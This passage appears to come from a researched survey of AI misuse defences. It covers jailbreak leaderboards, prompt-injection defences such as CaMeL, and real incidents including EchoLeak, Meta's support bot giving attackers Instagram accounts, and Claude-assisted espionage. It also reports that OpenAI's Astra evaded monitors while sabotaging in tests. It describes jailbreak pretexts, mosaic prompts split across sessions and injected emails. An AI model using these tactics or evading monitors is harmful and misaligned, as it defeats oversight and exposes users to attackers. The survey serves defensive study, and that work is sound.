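| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The counts cover combinations that were universal in at least one domain. The hundreds of jailbreaks came from the expert's list, while the prices are for random search. An expert would probably pay much less. About 77% of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5 and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random ones. Someone with that expert's experience would expect to break either model within a few tries. The techniques are often simple. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave compared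 many of the best ones to social engineering and said that hardly any of them work on their own.

FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result by saying that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that extracted harmful information in every domain. In the full report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and neither search found one for Grok 4.5 in biology. Expert combinations had produced ten jailbreaks in biology for the previous version, Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 blocked those but was about as weak or weaker in the other four domains, which suggests that its developer fixed the safeguards for biology but not for the other domains.

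The prices also depend on which of the attacker's expenses are counted. The launch statement puts a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24, while the report's more careful method puts it at $206. That method assumes the attacker screens each combination on eight requests, then uses about 100 more requests to confirm that a promising one is reliable. Without the screening, the price would be $954. All of these sums are small, so the choice of method hardly affects the conclusion about Grok.

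### What the zeros mean

The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol depend heavily on the choice of method. When none of 1,000 random combinations works, the rule of three puts the share that would work below about 0.3%, so an attacker drawing from the same pool would need at least 333 tries on average. Timm and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to estimate, with 95% confidence, that if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker would have to spend an average of at least $14,200 per domain, though a lucky attacker could spend far less.

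The figure of about $14,000 is also a bit odd. It is the same for all four models wherever the random search found nothing, although the companies charge different prices. It also stays the same whether the attacker screens each combination on no requests or on 30, which should change the cost considerably. It therefore looks like a common ceiling on what the method reports, and should not be read as an estimate of what breaking either model costs.

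More importantly, the bound applies only to random search among these combinations. The team left out adaptive attacks because running them against every model and request would have cost too much. The test therefore excludes Boundary Point Jailbreaking and most of the methods that did best against published defences. Timm and colleagues call it a minimum standard for this reason, since a model can pass it without being secure.

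GPT-5.5 passed FAR.AI's test, for example. The team found no universal jailbreak for the model in the week of 29 June, though AISI had earlier found one that worked on all of OpenAI's hacking requests. OpenAI updated its safeguards between the two tests, so the results don't contradict each other. But they don't show whether the update stopped AISI's attack or FAR.AI didn't try anything like it.

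The test may also have missed some successful attacks. When the team checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the automated judges had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as jailbreaks. If those error rates applied evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured score of 75%. In that case, the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. The judges' errors are less likely to explain the zeros, because the hand-checked sample for the previous versions of GPT and Claude contained no real jailbreaks.

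The comparison between companies still holds. The same attacks, mostly assembled from public ideas, broke two models easily and failed against the other two. Timm and colleagues credit that resistance to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, most of which the companies have described publicly. This is good evidence that ordinary engineering can stop low-effort attacks. However, a user whom Claude refuses can try Grok, so the overall risk depends heavily on whichever sufficiently capable model has the weakest safeguards.

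### Why Gleave changed his mind

Gleave spent about a decade working on attacks of this kind, mostly convinced that nobody would solve the problem. His 2024 experiments with classifiers led him to conclude that attackers had the advantage. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he reversed that view for one kind of misuse, in which a model gives detailed harmful help over many turns, saying "it seems like it's defense dominant with the right technologies".

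His reason is that such help is much harder to extract than a single wrong label from an image classifier. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs the model to interpret the request correctly and then produce thousands of words of coherent answers without refusing or triggering a monitor. The attacker can't simply scramble the request to hide its meaning from the monitor, because the model has to be able to interpret it.

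Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, and a monitor can read that too. Gleave finds it very hard to stop a jailbroken model from discussing its intended actions there. If he could have only one safeguard, he would make the model reason first and have a monitor read the whole transcript. His second choice would be to train the model to reason about whether to refuse, which would improve the decision and make the chain of thought easier to monitor.

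In the same interview, he estimated that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. His claim is therefore about how much effort it takes to break the best models, not whether it can be done, and it is compatible with AISI's record of breaking everything it tried.

### Replies to Gleave

A long conversation helps the defender only if the monitor has a fresh chance of catching the attacker at each step. If the attacker has found a disguise that the monitor can't recognize, later steps are no riskier than the first. The riddles and substitute names that fooled Anthropic's older output classifier were such disguises. Anthropic responded with the exchange classifier, which made them harder for attackers to find but did not eliminate them.

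An attacker can also ask for the pieces of a mosaic prompt in separate conversations or from separate accounts. OpenAI says Astra's safeguards are better at using context from other conversations, which should help against someone with a single account. Closing accounts helps less. Anthropic blocks users in China, but Gleave says everyone he knows there has a Claude account, because resellers make bans cheap to get around. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit, so that each new account costs the attacker money without the company having to check anyone's identity.

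Gleave's favourite safeguard may also be getting weaker. OpenAI found that Astra, its newest model, controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. These tests put the model under unusual pressure, and they covered sabotage and deliberate underperformance, not help for a jailbreaker. Still, the results matter because Gleave's case relies on models revealing such information, and OpenAI is one of the two best-defended companies.

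Researchers also disagree somewhat about how much extra layers add. If two filters each miss 5% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% of attacks get past both, but if they always miss the same attacks, the second filter adds nothing. Gleave worries that probes make the layers more alike, because they read the same internal numbers that the model uses to produce its answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier made more independent mistakes than two separate classifiers did. Both may be right, because a probe could differ usefully from an outside filter and still fail on the same attacks as the model's own refusal training, a comparison that Cunningham and colleagues did not make.

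Davies gave a less hopeful forecast than Gleave in December 2025, a few months before the leaderboard. Over two years, his team had come up with more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress. He thought the field was "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries. But he also expected attacks to become more complex, and if Gleave is right, we would expect attacks to take more skill and time. The two therefore seem to disagree mainly about how hard attacks will eventually become.

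### Where Gleave's argument stops

Gleave makes an exception for dual-use work, where the same help serves honest and malicious people. Developers can refuse a wide range of biology questions without losing many customers, so an attacker has to disguise a request heavily before it looks safe. Developers can't refuse software requests as broadly, because AI companies earn much of their money from coding and writing a rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence on a computer, is not very different from writing an ordinary operating system driver.

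Chemistry falls in between. International conventions already list the chemical weapons agents, so the sensitive part is how to make them, and much of that knowledge has industrial uses. This may partly explain why Grok and Gemini did so much better on biology than on the other domains. Gleave also attributes the gap to timing, since companies started with biology and safeguards take about a year of work before they are ready for use.

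Refusing too much can also hurt defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to Gleave, investigators had to use an open-weight model because closed models refused to help analyse the attack. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic exempts approved users through a Cyber Verification Program, and he is surprised that Hugging Face apparently hadn't joined. Such exemptions would reduce the harm to defenders, but they also give attackers a reason to steal or rent an approved account.

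The other exception is open-weight models, for which Gleave's team has never needed more than a few hours. If every American company adopted the best safeguards, he expects the remaining misuse would move to these models.

### What an hour or a dollar measures

The time needed to break a model depends on who is attacking it and what tools and knowledge they have that day. AISI needed ten minutes to apply an attack that someone else had already published, but seven hours when it had to find a new one. Reusing that new attack might also have taken ten minutes. The seven hours is therefore a fair guide to the effort the first attacker needs, but a poor guide to the effort anyone else needs afterward.

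The effort needed to break a safeguard also depends on whether we count only the successful attacker's hours or everyone's. The red teamer who broke the final version of Anthropic's classifiers needed 30 hours, but all the participants together spent 1,736. At an illustrative wage of $100 an hour, the successful person's time would cost $3,000 and the group's would cost $173,600. A criminal deciding whether to try would have to account for the likelihood of finding nothing. A state that could hire the whole group would care about the larger figure.

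Timm and colleagues count only what an attacker pays the AI company to use its model. They assume that the attacker already has the software they used, which took skilled people time to write, and they warn that their figures are not absolute prices for anyone without it. By contrast, Gleave's figure of "weeks" is mostly labour. Three 40-hour weeks at the same invented wage would cost $12,000, which would strain many lone attackers but not a well-funded group.

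The definition of success can also exclude useful attacks. A jailbreak that works on 40% of requests fails the 75% test, but it may be enough for someone with one important question. An attacker who tried three such jailbreaks on each request would get answers to 78% of them if the jailbreaks' successes were independent. That is above the 75% threshold, but the leaderboard would still record no universal jailbreak for that model.

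Other omissions make the attacker's job look easier than it is. An official red team can keep going after thousands of refused requests, but a criminal who does so may lose the account or draw police attention. Timm and colleagues also didn't check whether the answers were accurate or would help anyone carry out an attack, and their judges could give full marks to a detailed answer containing a mistake that made it useless.

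## Designs that limit what a successful attack can do

The safeguards in the last two sections mostly try to keep an attacker from fooling a model. A designer can also assume that the attacker will sometimes succeed, and restrict what a fooled model can do. For some agents, this gives guarantees that hold even against attacks nobody has invented yet, though the agent completes fewer tasks. Restricting the model helps far less when the attacker is the user and the model's answer is itself harmful.

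### Why prompt injection may never go away

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compared prompt injection with SQL injection, a database attack that dates from the 1990s. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. If a website pastes a visitor's input straight into a command, a malicious visitor can type in commands of their own, and the database will run them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the input separate from the command.

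David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models do not separate instructions from data. Because a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, regardless of who wrote it, he considers models "inherently confusable" and thinks there may never be a complete fix.

He therefore wants ordinary software to constrain what the agent can do. For example, he likes the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, so an assistant reading a stranger's email could do only what the stranger could. If the remaining risk is too high, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool.

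OpenAI similarly says in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company had trained a model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. One email the attacking model wrote got the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI retrained the agent against such attacks but thought the nature of prompt injection made firm guarantees difficult.

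OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), published three months later, puts more emphasis on limiting the damage. It describes an attack from 2025 that looked like a colleague's routine email and worked half the time in testing. Filters usually miss such emails, because recognising one is like recognising a lie without context. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so it uses software to limit the refunds.

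Such limits have to cover the total as well as each case. If an attacker can fool the agent every time and refunds are limited to $100 per customer, 10,000 fake accounts will cost the company $1 million. A limit of $5,000 a day on all refunds caps the daily loss no matter how many accounts the attacker opens.

### How CaMeL works

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's earlier proposal to divide an agent between two models. Willison goes through the paper's main example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's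 name.

1. A "privileged" model reads the request and nothing else. It writes a short program to find the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document, and send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a step requires reading the notes, the interpreter passes them to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return a value such as an address.
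3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people allowed to read it. Anything derived from that value inherits the label, so the address carries a label showing that it came from the notes.
4. Before each tool runs, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy for sending email might allow only trusted recipients, or people who already have access to the document.

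An attacker might edit the notes to include an instruction to delete the user's files. The quarantined model may try to follow it but can't delete anything, and the privileged model never receives the instruction. A cleverer attack would be to replace Bob's address with the attacker's. Willison's original design would then send the document to the attacker, because the program's steps are what the user wanted and only the address is wrong. CaMeL stops this at step 4, since the attacker's address is not on the list of trusted recipients.

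CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add steps to the program, and that a value can't reach a tool whose policy forbids it. These guarantees hold even if neither model recognises an attack, but they depend on several assumptions. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that the user's request and the outputs of some tools must be trustworthy. The interpreter must also work correctly, and somebody must have written the right policies. A user who copies a stranger's text into the request breaks the first assumption without knowing it.

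### What the guarantee costs

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the result by saying that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks with comparable performance. Developers of rival designs have since run CaMeL themselves and found a much larger drop in task completion.

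In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) used AgentDojo's banking tasks. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) used its tasks set in the messaging program Slack. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run on the full set of AgentDojo tasks. In the table, "without policies" means CaMeL still kept its two models apart but checked no labels.

| AgentDojo tasks | Completed without policies | Completed with policies | Successful attacks with policies |
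|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 67–71% | 38% | 0 of 588 |
| Slack | 62–81% | 19–29% | 0 of 1,260 |
| Full set | Not reported | 30% | 0 of 629 |

All three runs gave similar results, though rivals have little incentive to get the best out of CaMeL and the runs used different models from the original. The first two show that most of the loss in usefulness comes from the policies rather than from splitting the agent in two. This may be because, as in the example with Bob, a real address also comes from the notes and so carries the same label as a forged one. Unless Bob is already on a trusted list, the interpreter has to block both addresses or ask the user.

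The restrictions also accumulate as an agent reads more. *APPA* (2026), another labelling design, gives each piece of data a set of permitted readers R and a trust level t. When an agent combines two pieces, the result has the label

(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)),

that is, only the readers permitted for both pieces, and the lower of the two trust levels. If Alice and Bob may read one document while Bob and Carol may read another, a summary of both can go only to Bob. One more source that Bob may not read leaves nobody to send it to.

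Some legitimate tasks require an agent to follow instructions from outside sources, such as a software manual. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests accepting documentation that carries a verified signature, or asking a person to approve the exception. With a person to ask, an agent could complete some of the tasks that the policies block in a benchmark, which has no user. But people who get many approval requests stop reading them, and Willison worries about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

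Developers can instead build agents that do less. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper whose designs prevent an agent from taking on arbitrary tasks. That restriction may be fine for an assistant that only books meetings, but it doesn't suit a general-purpose one well.

### Testing a guarantee

The zeros in the table's last column are weaker evidence than they look. In the Slack tests, every attack failed even with CaMeL's policies switched off, so those tests can't show that the policies helped. The tests also used AgentDojo's stock attacks, whereas adaptive search broke most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested on the same benchmark.

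Zhou and colleagues ran a more demanding test on their own design, ELBA. An ELBA agent acts by writing programs in a language whose rules restrict what each program may do, and the system checks each program before running it and rejects any that break the rules. The policies for Slack work like David C's rule, lowering the agent's privileges to those of the source it has just read. For the test, the researchers altered the code so that the part of the agent reading the attacker's text carried out the instructions in it, rather than looking for an injection that could fool the model.

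Without policies, between 16% and 42% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none of 2,940 succeeded by the researchers' count. The benchmark had scored 29 as successful, but the researchers checked these by hand and concluded that it had mistaken a harmless page visit for an attack. Policies also lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 67–76% to 40–48%.

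This is a better way to test such a design because the result doesn't depend on the testers' skill. If the software makes an attack impossible, there is no need for the rule of three from the first section, which bounds the failure rate when tests find no failures. The remaining risk is that the software has a bug or the policy allows something harmful.

### What an attacker can still do

CaMeL prevents an attacker from adding steps, but an attacker can still feed false information into the existing ones. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and an attacker replaces the file with a bill payable to the attacker. The agent will pay it unless the policy forbids payments based on files, which would also block real bills. Debenedetti and colleagues exclude this case from the attacks they promise to stop. Garby and colleagues report the same problem in their own system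 and think it marks the limit of what information tracking can do.

The program itself can also let untrusted data control the agent. When Garby and colleagues asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the privileged model wrote a program that read each instruction and called the matching tool. With the policies off, anyone who could edit the file could control the agent, even though the privileged model never read the file.

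The software can also contain errors. CaMeL's interpreter marks a value as secret if the program changes it because of a secret, but Garby and colleagues found that a program could also reveal a secret by leaving a value unchanged, which the interpreter does not account for. They found another leak in the loop that retries a failed program, which is outside the part of the system that tracks information. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and twenty such facts are enough to identify any whole-dollar bank balance up to about a million dollars.

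Both leaks require a program written to exploit them, and the privileged model writes the programs without access to the attacker's text. An attacker would therefore need another way to influence that model. Error messages might provide one, because they can contain untrusted data. CaMeL censors them before they reach the privileged model, but there is no formal guarantee that this is enough.

Garby and colleagues responded by designing a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and proving that it has a property called noninterference. In its basic form, this means that changing the untrusted inputs can't change the probabilities of the protected results, though it can affect whether the program finishes. A computer has checked the proof, which covers the interpreter that runs the agent. The guarantee still depends on developers labeling the data correctly and putting checks on every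 sensitive tool.

The agent built in LLMbda completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks, about as many as CaMeL without policies. It did so partly through an exception called endorsement, which lets a program declare a piece of untrusted data trustworthy. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both by changing a file that the agent had endorsed. Without endorsement, no attacks succeeded, but on the two models tested both ways, the share of tasks completed fell from 65% to 54% and from 75% to 63%. An adaptive attacker should therefore look for weaknesses in the exceptions that make a secure agent more useful.

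Some policies concern a whole task rather than a single step. For example, a security team's agent might have to close or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. CaMeL can't naturally express this rule because it checks one tool call at a time. The extension by Nikolaou and colleagues checks the whole program before it runs and sends the privileged model an example of any violation so the model can try again. The extension simplifies loops to make this check possible, so it may reject some safe programs.

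### Agents that use a screen

CaMeL works best with tools whose effects are clear, such as one that sends an email to a given address. Many newer agents operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A click might log the user in or delete a file, so it is hard to write a policy about clicks. These agents also normally look at the screen before choosing each action, which CaMeL's privileged model must not do.

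In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model writes a long program in advance, with a branch for each situation it can foresee, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The programs average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. Foerster and colleagues report that the agent retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure is for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five attempts at each of 109 tasks, apparently those it could do without the defence. The protected agent completed 28% of them on the first attempt, which is the more relevant figure for someone who wants an email sent once.

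An attacker still can't add steps, but can influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to a website the attacker had chosen. They call this branch steering. Checking the screen against the page's underlying code stopped the attack on some advertisements but not others, and a second model had trouble telling fake notices from real ones. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes checking each web request against what the current branch should need. This check can be fairly precise if the developers have an approved map of the website.

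### What products do

The protections in products are less complete, though some follow the same principle. OpenAI looks for combinations of a source and a sink. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, and a sink is an action that could do harm, such as opening a link that contains private information. OpenAI's Safe Url system tries to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. When it detects this, it either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the action. OpenAI also uses Safe Url in Atlas and in its research agent. Its guidance gives no figures for how often the system misses a leak.

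Zhou and colleagues mention that Google's Chrome restricts which websites its agents can read or change. This can limit the damage from a hijacked agent without requiring the system to track every value, although the agent can still misuse the websites it is allowed to visit.

Simple permission rules can also fail. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, checks commands against lists of what the user has allowed or denied before running them. In March 2026, according to a bug report cited by Zhou and colleagues, the software checked only the first of several commands joined together, so a forbidden command could follow a permitted one. A company can fix such a bug permanently, unlike a weakness in the model itself, but an attacker who finds it first can get a forbidden command past the check without fooling anyone.

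### When the answer is the harm

All these designs protect a user from other people's text, but a jailbreaker who wants help with a weapon is the user. CaMeL would treat the request as trusted, write a program to answer it, and show the answer to the person who asked, which is normally permitted. Limiting the agent's tools may stop it from attacking a computer network, but not from explaining how to make a toxin. The remaining options are to keep the model from knowing the answer or to make the model less likely to give it.

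### Removing knowledge from the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested the first option in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Filtering is especially attractive for open-weight models, because an attacker can easily remove refusal training but can't uncover knowledge that the model never acquired.

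An attacker can try to put the knowledge back by training the model further. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, roughly the length of 2,000 books. Earlier methods, which try to make a model safe after it has been trained, resisted it for less than a tenth as long. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. Legitimate researchers who study dangerous pathogens would still lose some help, and a provider can't restore it for approved users by switching off a filter.

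Filtering protects best against a novice who doesn't know what to look for. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool, so an attacker who has the right papers can get help understanding them. An attacker can also collect more training text than the experimenters did. The models tested were far smaller than today's leading ones, which may be better at inferring what the filter removed. *Deep Ignorance* therefore provides evidence that filtering makes attacks harder, but it doesn't guarantee that an adaptive attacker will fail.

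### Asking several models to agree

Consensus sampling, which Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025, does come with a mathematical bound. It combines n models in the hope that at least s of them are safe, without needing to know which ones or how to recognise an unsafe answer. Each round has three steps:

1. Choose one of the models at random and have it write an answer.
2. Calculate how likely each of the n models was to write that exact answer.
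3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all n, and accept the answer with that probability.

If the system rejects the answer, it tries again, and after R failed rounds it gives no answer at all.

The chance of drawing a particular answer in a round is the average of all n probabilities. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance leaves the average of the s smallest. That can't be more than the average for the s safest models, so

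P(unsafe answer) ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models).

Suppose an attacker controls two of five models and makes them always give the same harmful answer, while each of the other three has a one-in-a-million chance of giving it. With s = 3, the chance that the system returns that answer is one in a million per round, or at most one in 100,000 over ten rounds. A system that instead used the answer of one model picked at random would return it about 40% of the time.

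However, the system often gives no answer. In this example, the attacker's models assign zero probability to every harmless answer, so even if the three safe models behave identically, each round succeeds only a third of the time. The chance of no answer is then 30% after three rounds and 1.7% after ten. Real models phrase answers differently, which makes agreement less likely, especially on long answers. More rounds make an answer more likely, but they also raise the upper limit on risk.

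*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises consensus sampling for these refusals and argues that it becomes highly vulnerable when unsafe models collude. The first criticism is fair, but the second needs qualifying. Colluding models can block harmless answers, which makes a larger share of the remaining answers unsafe, but they can't break the bound while s models remain safe.

The same paper proposes a version that always answers. If every round fails, it shortlists up to s of the rejected answers with the highest chances of acceptance. From these it returns the one with the highest total probability among the n − s models that favour it most. The new limit on risk is

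R × (average risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

where Z is the chance that a round succeeds and ρ is the chance that the final choice is unsafe. The paper treats the second part as negligible when R is large and reports better safety than the original in experiments. With few rounds, though, it can be enormous. In the five-model example with R = 3, the attacker's two models are certain of their harmful answer, so it wins the final choice whenever it is among the three rejected answers (assuming the safe models spread their probability over several answers). The new version would return the harmful answer about 28% of the time, when the original would almost always have given no answer.

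An adaptive attacker can void either version's guarantee by finding a jailbreak that works on several models, because the bound depends on how many models are safe for that particular prompt. If a jailbreak gets a harmful answer from every model half the time, the bound for ten rounds is above 100% and so provides no guarantee. Such jailbreaks are plausible, since some attacks in Jain and colleagues' experiments carried over from one model to another.

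Even while the assumption holds, the bound covers only a single request, so the risk accumulates when an attacker makes many.

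## The record of real attacks

Tests can measure how hard a system is to break, but the only evidence of how many people try and what they do once they succeed comes from real attacks. By October 2026, the public record included espionage, extortion, hijacked accounts and bomb-making advice for an armed group. It included no catastrophe traced to an AI exploit, but that absence is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem.

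### An email trap and a gullible support assistant

In June 2025, the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a prompt injection against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's email and files. An outsider could email the user hidden instructions. If the user later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could read the email and leak private data through a link that loaded without a click. The attack got past Microsoft's injection filter and its restrictions on outside links. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers. The only known attackers were Aim Security's researchers, so EchoLeak was a near miss.

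The hackers who took over Instagram accounts in 2026 needed much less ingenuity. They asked Meta's AI support assistant to replace the victim's email address with their own, and it did, according to Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms*. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that hackers advertised stolen accounts for sale and shared the method on Telegram, and that the news site 404 Media exposed it. The hackers posted AI-generated images from the dormant Obama White House account. MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) reports that the retailer Sephora was also a victim, and that some people could neither recover their accounts through the assistant nor reach a human. Meta said on Monday 1 June that it had fixed the flaw, but the next day more users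 reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked.

The system failed to verify who was asking. If ordinary software had required confirmation from the old email address, the attack would have failed however easily the model could be manipulated. But a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026) explains that Meta wanted the assistant to help people who had lost access to their old address, and a strict rule would have turned them away too.

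### Spies and extortionists

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers, a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, got past Claude's refusal training by telling it they were a cybersecurity firm testing defences. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work on its own, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached a small number of them.

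Less than a year later, Anthropic had found this way of working in every class of attacker it investigated. One case in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, that automated its adaptation. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware until nothing detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. If attackers can rewrite malware with almost no effort or money, they can get past each new detection rule just as easily.

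The same report describes criminals Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider and broke into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. They also stole victims' API keys, the credentials that let software use an AI model, and used one of those keys to run further attacks for about three weeks. Charging a deposit for new accounts, as Gleave suggests, wouldn't stop attackers from using stolen keys, because someone else has already paid for the account.

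Attackers also search for exploits much as researchers do. One AI laboratory wanted to train its own model on Claude's hidden reasoning. It sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract that reasoning. The vast majority of the techniques failed, but the laboratory then used the successful ones in a much larger campaign.

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. This one bypassed two-factor authentication in a widely used system administration tool, according to Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026). Criminals planned to use it widely, but Google says in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that finding it first "may have prevented"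 this. Google doesn't believe they used its own model, Gemini, and hasn't identified the one they did use, so it is unclear whether that model had any safeguards and, if so, which failed.

### Weapons and armed groups

HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes a study by Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two factions in northeast Nigeria. Interviewees from one faction said that foreign jihadists had visited their camps between 2023 and 2025 to teach commanders how to prompt and jailbreak chatbots. Both factions had set up units to question the models, manage paid subscriptions and pass the answers to commanders. Interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. When a model refused, trained users tried to work around the refusal, asked the foreign trainers for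 help or switched accounts.

The defectors credited AI with more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. These are recollections, though, and Juelich doesn't measure how much AI helped or claim that it made any attack possible. She also didn't test whether the same jailbreaks work on the latest safeguards. Her study is stronger evidence that a violent group with few technical resources will train people to jailbreak models and keep trying after refusals.

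Anthropic directly observed a cell in northern Yemen using several copies of Claude Code as software engineers for a guided rocket, with one writing code and another reviewing it. Claude's safeguards blocked many requests, but the cell hid the purpose of the work and split it across sessions, as in a mosaic prompt. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the cell had built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude.

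The five biology cases in Anthropic's report involve working scientists, and the company doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm. In one, a platform gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and the platform began routing biology prompts to more permissive models. In another, the classifiers confined a researcher working on bird flu to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. So the classifiers limited what Claude contributed, but they couldn't stop people from using other models.

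### What the counts leave out

Counts of such cases don't reliably show trends in misuse. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware, lists 37 groups for Anthropic's September 2026 report but omits the Russian espionage group, which brings the count to 38. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or novel, so these groups are neither a complete count nor a representative sample. If the next report names 60 groups, the cause could be more misuse, better detection or a longer report.

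Anthropic mostly sees its own traffic, and it can miss things even there. Former Boko Haram members named Claude as a tool the group had used, yet all six weapons cases in the report come from China, Russia and Yemen. The group may have stopped using Claude before the period the report covers, December 2025 to August 2026, or Anthropic may not have noticed. A more systematic search of 30 days of activity linked to what the company calls adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This count is closer to a rate because the period and population are defined, but it leaves out anyone whose institution Anthropic didn't identify.

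Studies of criminal forums are less alarming. Researchers from Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde analysed 97,895 threads and found AI mostly in low-skill schemes such as spam and romance scams, according to Particle's *Major Study Finds Generative AI Has Yet to Transform Cybercrime*. The major chatbots' safety rules limited harmful answers, and most jailbreaks soon stopped working. The developer of one "dark AI" service admitted, in a post quoted by MEXC, that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Anthropic, by contrast, says attackers no longer need to be skilled to carry out sophisticated attacks. Both could be right, because the forum study describes ordinary criminals while Anthropic selects the most striking cases. We also learn little from forums about spies or criminals good enough to keep quiet. But Anthropic sells the model whose power it describes, and outsiders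 can't check its logs.

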